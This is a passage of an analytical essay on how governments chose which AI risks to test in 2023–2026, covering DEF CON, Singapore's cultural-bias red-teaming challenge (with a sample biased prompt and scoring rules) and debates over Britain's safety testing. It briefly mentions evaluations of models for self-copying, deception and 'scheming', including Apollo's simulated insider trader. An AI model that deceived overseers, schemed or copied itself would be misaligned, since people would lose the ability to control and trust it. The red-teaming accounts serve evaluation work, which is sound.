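The percentages are shares of the attempts that contestants chose to submit, so 76% does not mean that the chatbots got three-quarters of their sums wrong. The contestants held more than 17,000 conversations, about six for every submission. The data did not identify which company's model gave which answer. The models were not equivalent, because some companies provided research versions with little safety training while others provided products with extra filters. Staff from Cohere and Google, whose models were in the test, co-wrote the organisers' report,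 though they described the analysis as independent.

This event showed that people could produce such failures, but not how often they occur in normal use. Even so, it was a large, government-sponsored test of leading models for present-day harms, and it took place before Bletchley. Governments in 2023 could therefore find outside help with present-day harms as well as catastrophic risks. The event's four categories did not include biological weapons or autonomous action, which would have been hard to test safely with a crowd.

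### Singapore's test of cultural bias

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both regulates and promotes the digital economy, organised its first red-teaming challenge in late 2024. Its partner was Humane Intelligence, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). The *Event Report* (2024) from the University of Tokyo, which took part, also names both as organisers. Humane Intelligence helped run the preparatory workshops, provided the software for testing the models, and worked with IMDA to choose the categories and analyse the results.

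The testers were 54 specialists from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. IMDA did not expect them to know how to evaluate a language model, so it trained them. Most had none of the frontier experience that Hogarth counted in Britain.

IMDA used two online workshops in October to decide which biases to test for. It began with nine kinds, drawing on a benchmark written for English speakers in the United States, and asked participants for at least ten examples from their own countries. Participants then voted on their main concerns. Gender, geography and social class came up in at least half the countries, but Indian participants added caste and South Koreans added physical appearance. Vietnamese participants pointed out that age bias in Vietnam tends to favour the old over the young. An American or British tester would probably have missed some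 of these.

In November the testers spent half a day with four models: Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and Singapore's SEA-LION. Code names hid which was which. The testers had to write as ordinary users and avoid hacking tricks. In one sample prompt, a user says that a new colleague may soon be pregnant and asks how to suggest to the boss that the company shouldn't keep her. The prompt tests whether the model goes along with the user's assumption.

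Testers flagged 2,209 responses as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them, about 60%. Of the accepted cases, 26.1% involved gender, 22.8% involved race, religion and ethnicity, and 22.6% involved geography or national identity. An online round in December attracted 308 people from seven countries and produced another 1,887 accepted cases.

IMDA concluded that bias was not hard to find in everyday use, noting that 86.1% of the accepted cases in November needed only one prompt. But the scoring encouraged single-prompt cases. A tester earned three points for getting a biased answer with one prompt and one point for taking three prompts, because IMDA wanted short examples it could turn into an automated test. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted cases. Safeguards may be weaker outside English, or the result may partly reflect that people found it easier to spot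 bias in their first language. IMDA acknowledged the language problem and called its findings "indicative signals".

The annotators' standard was also fairly strict. IMDA's examples of biased responses included answers about which Chinese city is the richest, though that could simply be a question about income. The numbers are therefore a poor measure of how often the models are biased. The catalogue of examples is more valuable, and producing it required specialists from each country.

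### One lender and several governments

The comparison initially appears to support the supply explanation. Governments looked at autonomy and deception when ARC Evals and Apollo Research helped them, and at bias and misinformation when Humane Intelligence did. RAND works on security, and the part of Biden's order that it reportedly helped to draft is mostly about security.

Governments choose their lenders, so a match between lender and test does not show who influenced whom. If Singapore already cared about how AI treats Asian languages and cultures, it had good reason to pick Humane Intelligence. Gifts raise the same problem because donors often support people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner noted in its report on Matheny and Buchanan.

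One way around this is to compare a single lender's work with different government partners. If the lender decides which risks to test, those risks should stay much the same. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) describes three exercises that Humane Intelligence ran in late 2024. The table also includes DEF CON.

| Exercise | Government partner | Testers | What they looked for |
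|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, August 2023 | OSTP | 2,244 | Factual errors, bias, misdirection and security failures |
| National pilot, September–October 2024 | NIST | 457 enrolled | Harmful food advice, faulty travel plans and film spoilers |
| Security conference near Washington, October 2024 | An unnamed US government body | Chosen from the 30 best scorers in the pilot | Six kinds of risk, from a published list, in office software |
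| Singapore, November–December 2024 | IMDA | 54 in person, 308 online | Cultural bias |

The risks changed with the partner. NIST, not Humane Intelligence, defined the pilot's three scenarios, and it is hard to see film spoilers as the particular concern of a group known for work on algorithmic ethics. Within a few weeks of that pilot, the same non-profit was helping IMDA to study caste and religious stereotypes. Here the government seems to have chosen the subject and the lender to have provided the method. (Chowdhury and an IMDA official are among the paper's authors, so it is an insiders' account, but they had no obvious reason to invent the spoilers.)

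A lender's method can still narrow the range of possible tests, even if the lender doesn't choose among them. Humane Intelligence specialises in bringing together many people, most of them not AI specialists, to prompt models and record what goes wrong. That works for finding bias, bad advice and simple security failures. It would not work for checking whether a model can copy itself to a new server, so a government that wanted to test for that would have had to go elsewhere.

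The Biden administration offers the reverse comparison, since several outside organizations helped one government. Within a few months, it took advice from RAND on its AI executive order and sponsored Humane Intelligence's event at DEF CON. The Blueprint behind the DEF CON tasks dates from 2022, so OSTP had written down its concern about discrimination before it had anyone to test for it. The administration seems to have found different organizations to help with different concerns.

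Later American policy supports the same conclusion. Trump repealed Biden's order within hours of returning to office in January 2025, which Fortune (2025) reported as a threat to efforts to stop government use of discriminatory AI. His administration then told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework, according to Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*. That framework was one of the two documents behind the DEF CON challenge. NIST was still in charge, but the new president wanted a different list of risks. Yet some tasks in a 2026 order on advanced AI resemble those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the newer order's cybersecurity provisions expand voluntary security oversight of frontier models. The Trump administration still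 wanted much of the security work, although it had no loyalty to Biden's advisers.

In 2026 IMDA's next challenge moved from bias to data leakage, with more than 80 participants from 14 countries. IMDA did not list Humane Intelligence among the partners it thanked in *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). The lender and the risk changed together again, but the cause is less clear this time. IMDA may have dropped bias because its partner had gone, or it may have wanted to study leaks and found other help. It kept the competitive format, which suggests that a government can continue to use a borrowed method without the people who brought it.

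These comparisons help least on autonomy. Biden's order required companies to report tests for self-replication, although the adviser linked to that section was RAND, not ARC Evals. A government evidently could take up the idea without ARC Evals as a partner. But the two governments did not arrive at it independently, because officials in both could have read about ARC's test in OpenAI's GPT-4 safety document. The idea could spread through a published document as well as through borrowed staff, so the original testers had wider influence, but lending their staff had less effect.

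## The criticism that the framing was imported

Critics of the early government tests objected to more than the choice of particular evaluators. They thought that governments, Britain's above all, had taken their idea of what makes AI dangerous from a small group of outsiders, at the expense of people whom AI was already harming. Different critics made different parts of this case, and several of them were writing about the Bletchley summit, with little to say about testing. Put together, the argument has four premises:

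1. The evaluators came from a community with shared assumptions.
2. Those assumptions determined what they tested.
3. The state adopted the tests without judging priorities for itself.
4. Attention to present-day harms fell as a result.

Someone can accept one premise of this criticism without accepting the next. A government could borrow its framing from a close-knit community and still choose its own tests, or it could neglect discrimination without any outside influence.

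### How close-knit the community was

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts with recognised competence in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applies this definition to AI researchers. The term is neutral, and a standard example is the experts who argued for limits on missile defences during the Cold War.

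Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jazwinska and three colleagues applied the idea to the safety community in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in *First Monday* in April 2024. They cited a 2022 conference paper by Hendrik Schopmans, a political scientist in Berlin, for a looser definition of such a community as one with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Not requiring anyone to recognise the experts' authority helps this definition fit the safety community, which gained much of its official standing in 2023, when governments began hiring from it.

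Ahmed and her colleagues began in 2022 with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. They then examined four areas where the community forms and spreads its ideas. A seminar notice from Princeton CITP, the technology-policy centre where they worked, lists these as web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They found that these activities reinforced one another. A student might read about AI risk on a forum, take career advice from people who shared the concern, and carry the same view of the problem into a job at a technology company or policy organisation.

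Ahmed said in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the members came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. Many had read the same few books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. They posted research on forums without peer review and built on each other's work quickly, because they thought the matter was urgent.

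This is good evidence that the community existed and had its own habits, but weaker evidence about how unusual those habits were. A study that starts from one effective-altruist fund will tend to find the people with the closest ties to effective altruism. The researchers also chose not to examine the ethics community in depth, so they had nothing to compare the safety community with. Ahmed had earlier worked at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of this agenda. None of the four sites was a government testing team, so the study can't show what members did once a ministry had hired them.

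Some people inside the field describe it similarly. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often work, live and socialise in the same small circles, and that METR has hired from effective-altruist funding and recruitment organisations. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so the publication had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The article also quotes David Krueger, one of the British Taskforce's first researchers, on the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding ordinary academic venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

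Krueger wrote that in 2023, the year he joined the Taskforce. At least one of the people Britain borrowed was therefore a public critic of the insularity that he supposedly carried into government. Members also disagree about research. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety was a Taskforce partner, has called the field's enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided". (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what happens inside a model by studying its components.)

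The best reply to the first premise is that the ethics community is nearly as close-knit. Roytburg and Miller mapped who wrote papers with whom and found that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety specialists, while the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. A government that had borrowed only from the ethics community would also have imported shared assumptions. The real difference may be larger than five percentage points, because conference papers leave out the forums where the safety community has much of its discussion, but ethics researchers are unlikely to be an open group.

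The premise is partly true. The four core safety organisations among Britain's eleven partners shared a view of where the danger lay, but RAND, Trail of Bits and the commercial suppliers mostly came to AI in other ways.

### From assumptions to tests

An evaluator has to decide what to look at before testing anything, and a theory of how AI does harm makes some observations seem much more important than others. Wang traces one theory to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. In this tradition the danger lies in the machine itself, apart from how anyone uses it, so an evaluator who accepts it will want to know what a model can do on its own. An evaluator who thinks the danger lies in how an employer or a police force uses a system will want to see that organization's decisions.

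In the historical study *The global governance of … what exactly?* (2026), Schopmans develops the point into a theory of governance. He argues that experts helped to create "AI" as something to be governed, and did not merely advise on a problem that governments had already noticed. They did this by competing to define what AI was and which problems it caused. The title of his 2022 paper names two of the competing pictures of AI, "coded bias" and "existential threat".

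*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) takes a similar approach to the present debate by comparing three manifestos: one from people who fear extinction, one from people who want to speed AI up, and one from critical scholars concerned with surveillance, labour exploitation and racial bias. The first group asks for technical alignment research and global containment, while the critical scholars want governments to deal with harms happening now. The comparison can show how a picture of AI suggests a policy, but not that an agency adopted it. Manifestos also exaggerate differences that many working researchers don't feel.

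*Activism by the AI Community* lists conditions under which an epistemic community tends to persuade policymakers. It helps if the experts are credible, have access to senior decision-makers, and get involved early, while the terms of the debate are still open. It also helps if there are respected numbers about a technical system and if the experts' goals are compatible with what the institution already values.

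The safety researchers around the Taskforce met most of these conditions in the summer of 2023. Christiano and Bengio sat on the advisory board before the government had settled on an agenda, and ARC Evals had pass-or-fail tasks for models. A specialist in workplace surveillance would have met fewer of the conditions, however sound her research. But compatibility with what an institution already values is nearly the same as demand. Security officials, for example, need little persuading that a new technology might help attackers.

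Some researchers also question how evaluators interpret their results. Quoted in Transformer, they compare studies of "scheming" AI, meaning AI that secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language experiments of fifty years ago. They argue that people who sincerely worry about rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour, especially when a small set of overlapping authors writes most of the papers. Apollo's simulated insider trader is the British demonstration most open to this criticism, although Apollo's chief executive was careful not to overstate what it showed.

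Heidy Khlaaf's criticism is more awkward for the Taskforce, because she had led its cyber work at Trail of Bits. In October 2024 she, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker published a paper on foundation models and the spread of military surveillance and targeting. They argued that debate about the dual use of AI had focused on a narrow set of cases, especially chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that this had obscured existing military uses of AI, in which mistakes can kill civilians. They also pointed out that personal data in a commercial model's training set could help someone find targets.

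Khlaaf and her co-authors were concerned with military targeting, which is a matter of security, so they were not asking testers to switch to fairness. Military targeting can kill people and is already happening, so it doesn't fit the usual division between catastrophic and present-day risks. It was also missing from Britain's published priorities. The safety community's assumptions may explain some of that omission, but a government that buys military AI has its own reasons to prefer testing what terrorists might do with a chatbot. The government's assumptions may therefore also have shaped what was tested, alongside those of the outside evaluators.

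Kalish (2025), in *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the United States and China between 2015 and 2024, also suggests that the state does much of the selecting. He concludes that the safety community had many attributes of an epistemic community but failed to win lasting influence in either country, because governments sidelined its advice when it conflicted with national power and technological competition. Kalish studied policy in general, not testing, but his account suggests that a community would be unlikely to determine a government's tests by its ideas alone, though it could succeed where the government already had a use for them.

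Shared assumptions therefore account much better for the tests of self-copying and deception than for those of cyber and biology.

### What the open letter complained about

Critics made their most public charge that the government had failed to judge for itself in an open letter to Sunak on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed it. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* lists Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, among the signatories.

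The letter called the summit "a closed door event" that was too focused on remote "existential risks". It described people being fired by algorithm, lenders profiling applicants by identity or postcode, and police using discredited software to predict crime. The signatories wanted the communities most exposed to AI to have an equal say. UNI Global Union, another signatory, called the exclusion of workers' voices "shameful".

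All of this concerns the agenda and guest list of a two-day meeting. The letter, as Cantwell-Corn quotes it, doesn't mention ARC Evals, Apollo, evaluations or the new AI Safety Institute, which Sunak had announced four days earlier. Its closest reference to any of them is a request that a wide range of expertise shape "the work that has to follow".

The signatories also complained that the companies building frontier systems were seeking to shape the rules. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, which helped to organise the letter, accused the government of letting businesses that profit from AI set Britain's agenda. The TUC's Kate Bell spoke of "tech bros and politicians". Nobody quoted in the announcement blamed effective altruists or non-profit evaluators. The letter therefore supports corporate demand as the source of the framing better than it supports the supply explanation.

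In Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, Burke said that British government bodies were already using AI and automated decisions in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale". If she was right, the government had systems of its own that it could have tested with the cooperation of other departments, without needing OpenAI or Google DeepMind to promise access. The Taskforce's remit was frontier models, so testing these systems may not have seemed like its job, but the government had set that remit.

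### What critics said about testing

Other critics questioned the choice of research agenda itself, some before the Taskforce had any partners. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the dangers of ever larger language models, including bias and environmental damage. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) recounts that Google dismissed Gebru while she was trying to publish it. On 31 March 2023 the paper's listed authors responded to a much-publicised letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that AI's harms were already present and came from the people and corporations deploying automated systems.

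In July, Lazar and Nelson made a similar argument in *Science* about Britain's new taskforce. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach to safety, which studies a model together with the people and institutions around it. The ethics community already had such expertise, and its work went beyond face recognition and hiring software. A workshop report from Shaping AI (2023), a publicly funded research project, found that expert controversies between 2012 and 2022 had covered structural problems with general-purpose AI, including bias, misinformation, exploitation of workers and the environmental impact of large models.

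Officials could have read these objections by the time Hogarth arrived, or learned of them within weeks, so ignorance is a poor excuse. But they may still have exercised judgement by weighing the critics' priorities and deciding against them.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, made the fullest criticism of testing itself in *Safety first?*, published on 17 May 2024, three days before the government released its first results. The paper draws on conversations with dozens of people who worked on evaluations or on safety in other industries.

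A company can train a model on the questions that testers will use, or choose evaluations on which it does well. The existing methods also favoured some risks over others and were particularly bad at assessing effects on minority groups. Small changes to a product can alter how the underlying model behaves and may undo its safeguards, so a test of one version is weak evidence of how the version people eventually use will behave.

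The institute's most basic objection was that a model's safety depends on where and how it is used. A regulator testing a drug knows fairly well who will take it and why, but a general-purpose model might be used in a school, a bank or a benefits office, and the same answer could be harmless in one and damaging in another. The institute wanted AISI to work with sector regulators and to study systems the government was piloting.

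It also thought that voluntary testing had failed by its own standards. By its account, three of the four major developers had not given AISI the early access to their latest models that it had requested. It wanted the law to compel access and to let AISI and regulators block a release.

This argument applies to both sides of the dispute between the two research communities. If a model's safety depends on its setting, then adding a bias test to the British programme would not have fixed the programme. The career test at Bletchley had the fault that the institute described, and a test of whether a model can write malicious code has it to a lesser degree, because that ability is dangerous in many settings. ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, however, quotes the institute's associate director, Andrew Strait, as saying that current testing methods "can provide useful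 insights" but that policymakers should be wary of relying on them.

### Whether the state judged for itself

The best reply to the charge that the British government adopted the framing uncritically is that its stated priorities were broader than those its partners would have given it. When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology introduced AISI, it said that governments needed their own "technical and sociotechnical expertise", which is close to what Lazar and Nelson had asked for four months earlier. In the same document, the department promised tests for bias and other present-day harms, so the government had at least heard the other side of the debate.

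AISI then dropped some of those harms from its February agenda, which is harder to defend. It gave no explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone compared the risks or the staff simply continued with the tests they had.

*The Limits of Authoritative Knowledge*, a conference paper by Schopmans based partly on interviews about European regulation, gives another reason for suspicion, though not a conclusive one. It argues that experts find it unusually hard to agree on emerging technologies. People can observe the climate, but rival groups of experts disagree about what AI is. Schopmans expects international organisations to act less decisively when no expert account has become authoritative.

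Britain went from announcing a taskforce to demonstrating tests in about six months, while experts were still arguing in public. If Schopmans's expectation also holds for national governments, something must have settled the question for British officials. They may have listened mainly to one group, or ministers may have already wanted a summit on extreme risks and needed no consensus. Ahmed favours something like the first explanation. On Overthink she wondered how fragile institutions must have been that "they so quickly fell for this hype". But she was talking about universities and companies as well as governments, and she assumed that the concern was hype.

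The third premise, as critics usually put it, is probably too strong. The state did judge which risks were priorities in 2023, and it included present-day harms among them. It appears to have exercised much less judgement, or at least less visible judgement, when it turned those priorities into a working programme.

### Public attention

People argue most about the last premise, often under the name "distraction". Roytburg and Miller describe the worry as "deferred justice", in which society postpones fairness for marginalised groups until someone has dealt with speculative future risks. In a June 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a later article on the public debate about risk, quotes the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

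The word "distraction" covers several losses. The public might worry less about bias. Charities and governments might spend less on it. Researchers might stop studying it, or testers might use their limited access to a model to test for something else. Evidence about one of these losses can be nearly useless for judging another.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments on public worry about AI, with 10,800 participants in total. Separate groups read five headlines with opening lines about existential threats, immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the text from real news stories so that it all had the same style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how serious they would be.

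In the first survey, the headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

The one possible exception was in the second survey, where people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of comparisons, the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the third survey didn't reproduce it. The difference is probably noise, but the second survey was the only one with British participants, who made up half the sample, so it would be worth repeating in Britain before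 treating the question as settled there.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, treats the paper as showing that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a statement from the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

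The experiment measured what people think shortly after reading a handful of headlines, so it couldn't measure the effect of a year of such headlines or what happens when a minister reads them. It also used rating scales, which don't make respondents prioritize. A respondent can give both bioweapons and discrimination nine out of ten, but a team of 23 researchers can't spend most of its time on both.

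### Money for the critics of present-day harms

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and places himself closer to the safety community, looked for signs of displacement. He examined new policies, web searches, grants to ethics organisations and the social-media followings of ethics advocates. He also considered whether fear of climate change had distracted people from other environmental damage.

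For web searches, Grunewald built a simple statistical model to estimate how interest in other topics changed when interest in existential risk from AI rose by one standard deviation, after allowing for interest in AI generally. For most topics he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, and searches for copyright fell by about the same amount. He treated copyright as the only possible exception to his finding that interest in current harms had not fallen, but his figures include a second, a tiny drop of 0.1 standard deviations in searches for "AI ethics" (95% interval −0.24 to −0.02). He also acknowledged that the model left out factors that might affect interest in both existential risk and the other topics, so all of these numbers are weak evidence.

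The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. It gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. On 1 November, the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Grunewald noted that foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so they may have decided on some of this money before the alarm of spring 2023.

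He also counted the Bletchley agenda as some evidence for displacement, since three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. He thought Biden's executive order was stronger evidence against it because the order addressed so many present-day harms.

All this makes a general collapse of interest in the ethics community's work unlikely, but it doesn't reveal much about government testing. Ford doesn't pay for AISI's researchers, and a larger grant to a campaign group doesn't mean a bias specialist takes part when a government tests a company's new model. Private foundations might even have given more because they thought governments were neglecting the subject, in which case rising grants would be a sign of displacement.

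### Staff, access and a fixed budget

Whether testing for extreme risks displaced testing for present-day harms inside a testing body depends on how its staff and money would otherwise have been used. Ministers had set aside the £100 million behind the British effort for building and adopting AI, so the turn to safety took nothing from bias testing. Without the alarm about extreme risks, there might have been no AISI, no Bletchley demonstrations and no government career test. On this comparison, fear of catastrophe slightly increased the state's testing for present-day harms, which had been almost nonexistent.

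Critics can reasonably answer that this sets a low standard. Once the team existed, its managers decided each month what its researchers should work on, and time spent on software agents was not available for bias testing. One kind of work therefore displaced the other almost directly, but how much depends on how managers divided the staff and whether they could have hired others for the neglected work. Chowdhury's short stay and Summerfield's arrival suggest that managers could recruit for societal subjects when they wanted to.

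Time with an unreleased model, by contrast, is scarce, so testers can't spend the hours they use for biology on anything else. Bias tests could have waited for the public release, but studies of users needed usage data, which early access didn't provide. If the safety agenda displaced anything in the negotiations, it was probably a request for that data.

Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Grunewald studied such decisions. AISI's records of hours, staff and computing costs for each subject would be much stronger evidence, particularly those between November 2023 and February 2024.

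### A criticism that accepts long-term risk

People who object to the dominance of catastrophic risk don't always dismiss it. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based organisation that investigates automated decisions, says in its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) that it takes short-term, medium-term and long-term risks seriously. The paper objects to how some people rank those risks.

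The critics mainly object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions now. Its supporters often compare actions by expected value, multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. If human extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, then in this calculation even a 1% chance of it outweighs any injustice to people alive today. The critics think such probabilities are personal judgements presented as measurements. They also argue that a benefit to one person doesn't cancel a violation of another's rights.

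They also suspect that slow disasters are being overlooked. Human rights abuses could erode democracy, which could leave countries unable to cooperate, and humanity could then be unable to deal with a real existential threat. They consider that path about as plausible as catastrophe from misaligned AI, but it is harder to model and gets less attention. They acknowledge that this claim needs empirical research.

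This is a fairly strong criticism of longtermist philosophy, but it applies less directly to the British tests, because someone can worry about engineered pandemics without giving any weight to people who will live a million years from now. Sunak and his officials talked about public safety and national security, which are reason enough to worry about a cyberattack on a hospital.

The paper's evidence on resources is thinner. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety, but a large sum for one subject doesn't show that another lost money. They also argue that speculative research absorbs much of the AI companies' safety effort, relying largely on job advertisements that Anthropic and OpenAI had posted at the end of August 2025.

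In the same footnote, they say both companies "appropriately prioritize" evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and they call these measures justified. They object to the "more speculative scenarios" beyond these risks. By that standard, AISI's microbiology questions need little defence, and the criticism applies mainly to the tests of self-copying and deception.

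## The argument that the tests filled a real gap

Even some critics of longtermism accept that AI companies and governments should test whether models can help with biological weapons. Defenders of the early tests go further. Their capacity-gap explanation is that governments tested for weapons and loss of control because no public body was already doing so, whereas victims of biased decisions could already get help from regulators, courts and researchers. If they are right, this gap is enough to explain the choice of risks, without anyone having steered it.

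### The case for testing catastrophic risks first

*National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter article from the Center for AI Safety, one of the Taskforce's partners, presents the new testing bodies as a response to the Collingridge dilemma. A government can control a technology most easily when it is new, but that is also when it knows least about the effects. Early tests provide some of that knowledge while the technology is still easy to control.

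This reasoning is most persuasive for harms that nobody can repair, such as an epidemic. If a lender rejects an applicant because of her race, a court can order it to compensate her, and the lender can change its model. A government with very few testers could therefore reasonably leave discrimination to institutions that act after harm occurs.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) wrote that governments had limited capacity to understand AI models. RAND had an interest in that conclusion, since it sells assessments of such models, but the American record supports it. In *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) report that work on OpenAI's GPT-4o at Los Alamos, a government nuclear weapons laboratory, began in July 2024, eight months after the Bletchley summit.

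Defenders can also point to secrecy. When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology founded AISI, it wrote that only governments could run evaluations on national security. Nuclear weapons are an obvious example, though the department gave none. If a model offers a plausible design detail, an outside tester may be unable to tell whether it is correct, and officials can't legally tell her, but a government specialist with clearance can check. For this reason, the American agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile began testing Anthropic's models in 2024.

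The secrecy argument applies to less of the early testing than it seems to. In biology, much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers, and Mouton and colleagues used neither classified information nor security clearances in their study. British testers had agreed not to type classified material into the companies' models, though they still had the advantage of being able to use secret knowledge to judge the answers. But evaluators didn't need secrets to see that an agent had failed to set up an email account. Secrecy may explain why a government wanted its own nuclear tests, and perhaps its own biological ones, but it can't explain the work of METR or Apollo Research.

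### What public bodies could do about bias in 2023

Discrimination did have institutions. This table lists six of the main ones in Britain and the United States.

| Body | What it could do about biased AI | Dealings with general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Equality and Human Rights Commission (UK) | Enforce equality law, support court cases, advise public bodies | None prominent in 2023 |
| Information Commissioner's Office (UK) | Demand information, audit companies, restrict the use of personal data | Warned Snap about its chatbot in October 2023 |
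| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (UK) | Research bias and fund other people's tools | Offered funding in 2023 for work on bias in a generative health model |
| Federal Trade Commission (US) | Investigate unfair or deceptive products and order changes | Demanded documents from OpenAI in July 2023 |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (US) | Sue employers over biased hiring software | None prominent in 2023 |
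| National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (US) | Test face recognition software and write guidance | Ran its own chatbot pilot in autumn 2024 |

Some of these bodies got results. In August 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled for $365,000 with a tutoring company, iTutorGroup, whose software had automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant had exposed the rule by, in effect, running her own bias audit. She applied again with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and got an interview.

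Her case also shows the weakness of acting only after someone has been harmed. The software followed a crude rule, and she suspected it. But a teenager who gets slightly less ambitious career advice from a chatbot has no reason to suspect bias and no second answer to compare it with. Somebody has to test the model for that kind of bias, because the people it affects won't know to complain.

NIST had the most testing experience. In December 2019 it published results for 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers, using about 18 million images of more than 8 million people. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times more often in some demographic groups than in others. In one-to-one matching, these errors were generally more common for African and East Asian faces than for eastern European ones, though some algorithms from China did well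 on East Asian faces. The differences were not inevitable, since they were much smaller for some of the most accurate algorithms.

NIST's procedure is relevant to Britain's difficulties over access because it shows that a public body could keep test questions from companies. Developers sent in their software, and NIST ran it on government computers with images the developers never saw. NIST was doing this four years before Downing Street began negotiating over the same problem.

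NIST's method for testing face recognition would not have transferred easily to language models. It depended on knowing whether two photographs showed the same person, and there is no comparable right answer for career advice. AI companies also refused to hand over the weights of their best models. But NIST's work shows that a technical agency could measure discrimination on a large scale, which makes it harder to treat discrimination as a matter only for lawyers.

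Regulators had legal powers that AISI lacked. AISI had staff who could test a model, but it could not require a company to provide one. In October 2023, the Information Commissioner's Office told Snap that the company might have failed to assess the privacy risks of My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. It closed the case in 2024, after Snap carried out a fuller assessment. The case was about privacy, not bias, but the regulator could insist on an answer.

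None of the six bodies is known to have published a bias test of a frontier language model in 2023. Anyone could use the released models, so lack of access doesn't explain this. In March 2024 Bloomberg journalists reported asking GPT-3.5 to rank equally qualified fictional CVs under different names. For some jobs, it put names distinctive to Black Americans at the top less often than others. A regulator could have run the same experiment cheaply. The more likely obstacles were staffing and remit, both of which the British government had acknowledged as problems in its March 2023 white paper.

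The capacity-gap explanation therefore rests on an uneven comparison between the regulators that dealt with bias and the lack of testers for weapons. Britain also had institutions that dealt with weapons, including a defence laboratory at Porton Down that studied chemical and biological threats and the National Cyber Security Centre inside GCHQ. Like the equality regulators, they knew a great deal about the harm but, as far as the public record shows, had little ability to test a frontier model for it. In both areas, the government had to build the testing itself.

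The remaining argument, that the harm could be irreparable, is a good reason to put biology first. To act on it, officials would have had to judge which gap mattered more. The capacity-gap explanation is strongest for loss of control, which had neither testers nor an established institution. But the supply explanation is also strongest there, because ARC Evals and Apollo brought the tests with them.

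### Testing a model without its users

Defenders can also argue that catastrophic risks are easier to measure before release than bias is. A tester can ask a model how to exploit a software flaw and check whether the answer is correct. Bias often depends on how people will use the model, which nobody fully knows in advance.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, published a framework that helps to test this argument. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, divide evaluation into three layers according to what the evaluator studies:

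- **Capability:** what the system and its components do, including its answers and the data behind them.
- **Human interaction:** what happens to the people who use it, and whether it works equally well for all of them.
- **Systemic impact:** what happens to institutions, the economy or the natural environment once many people use it.

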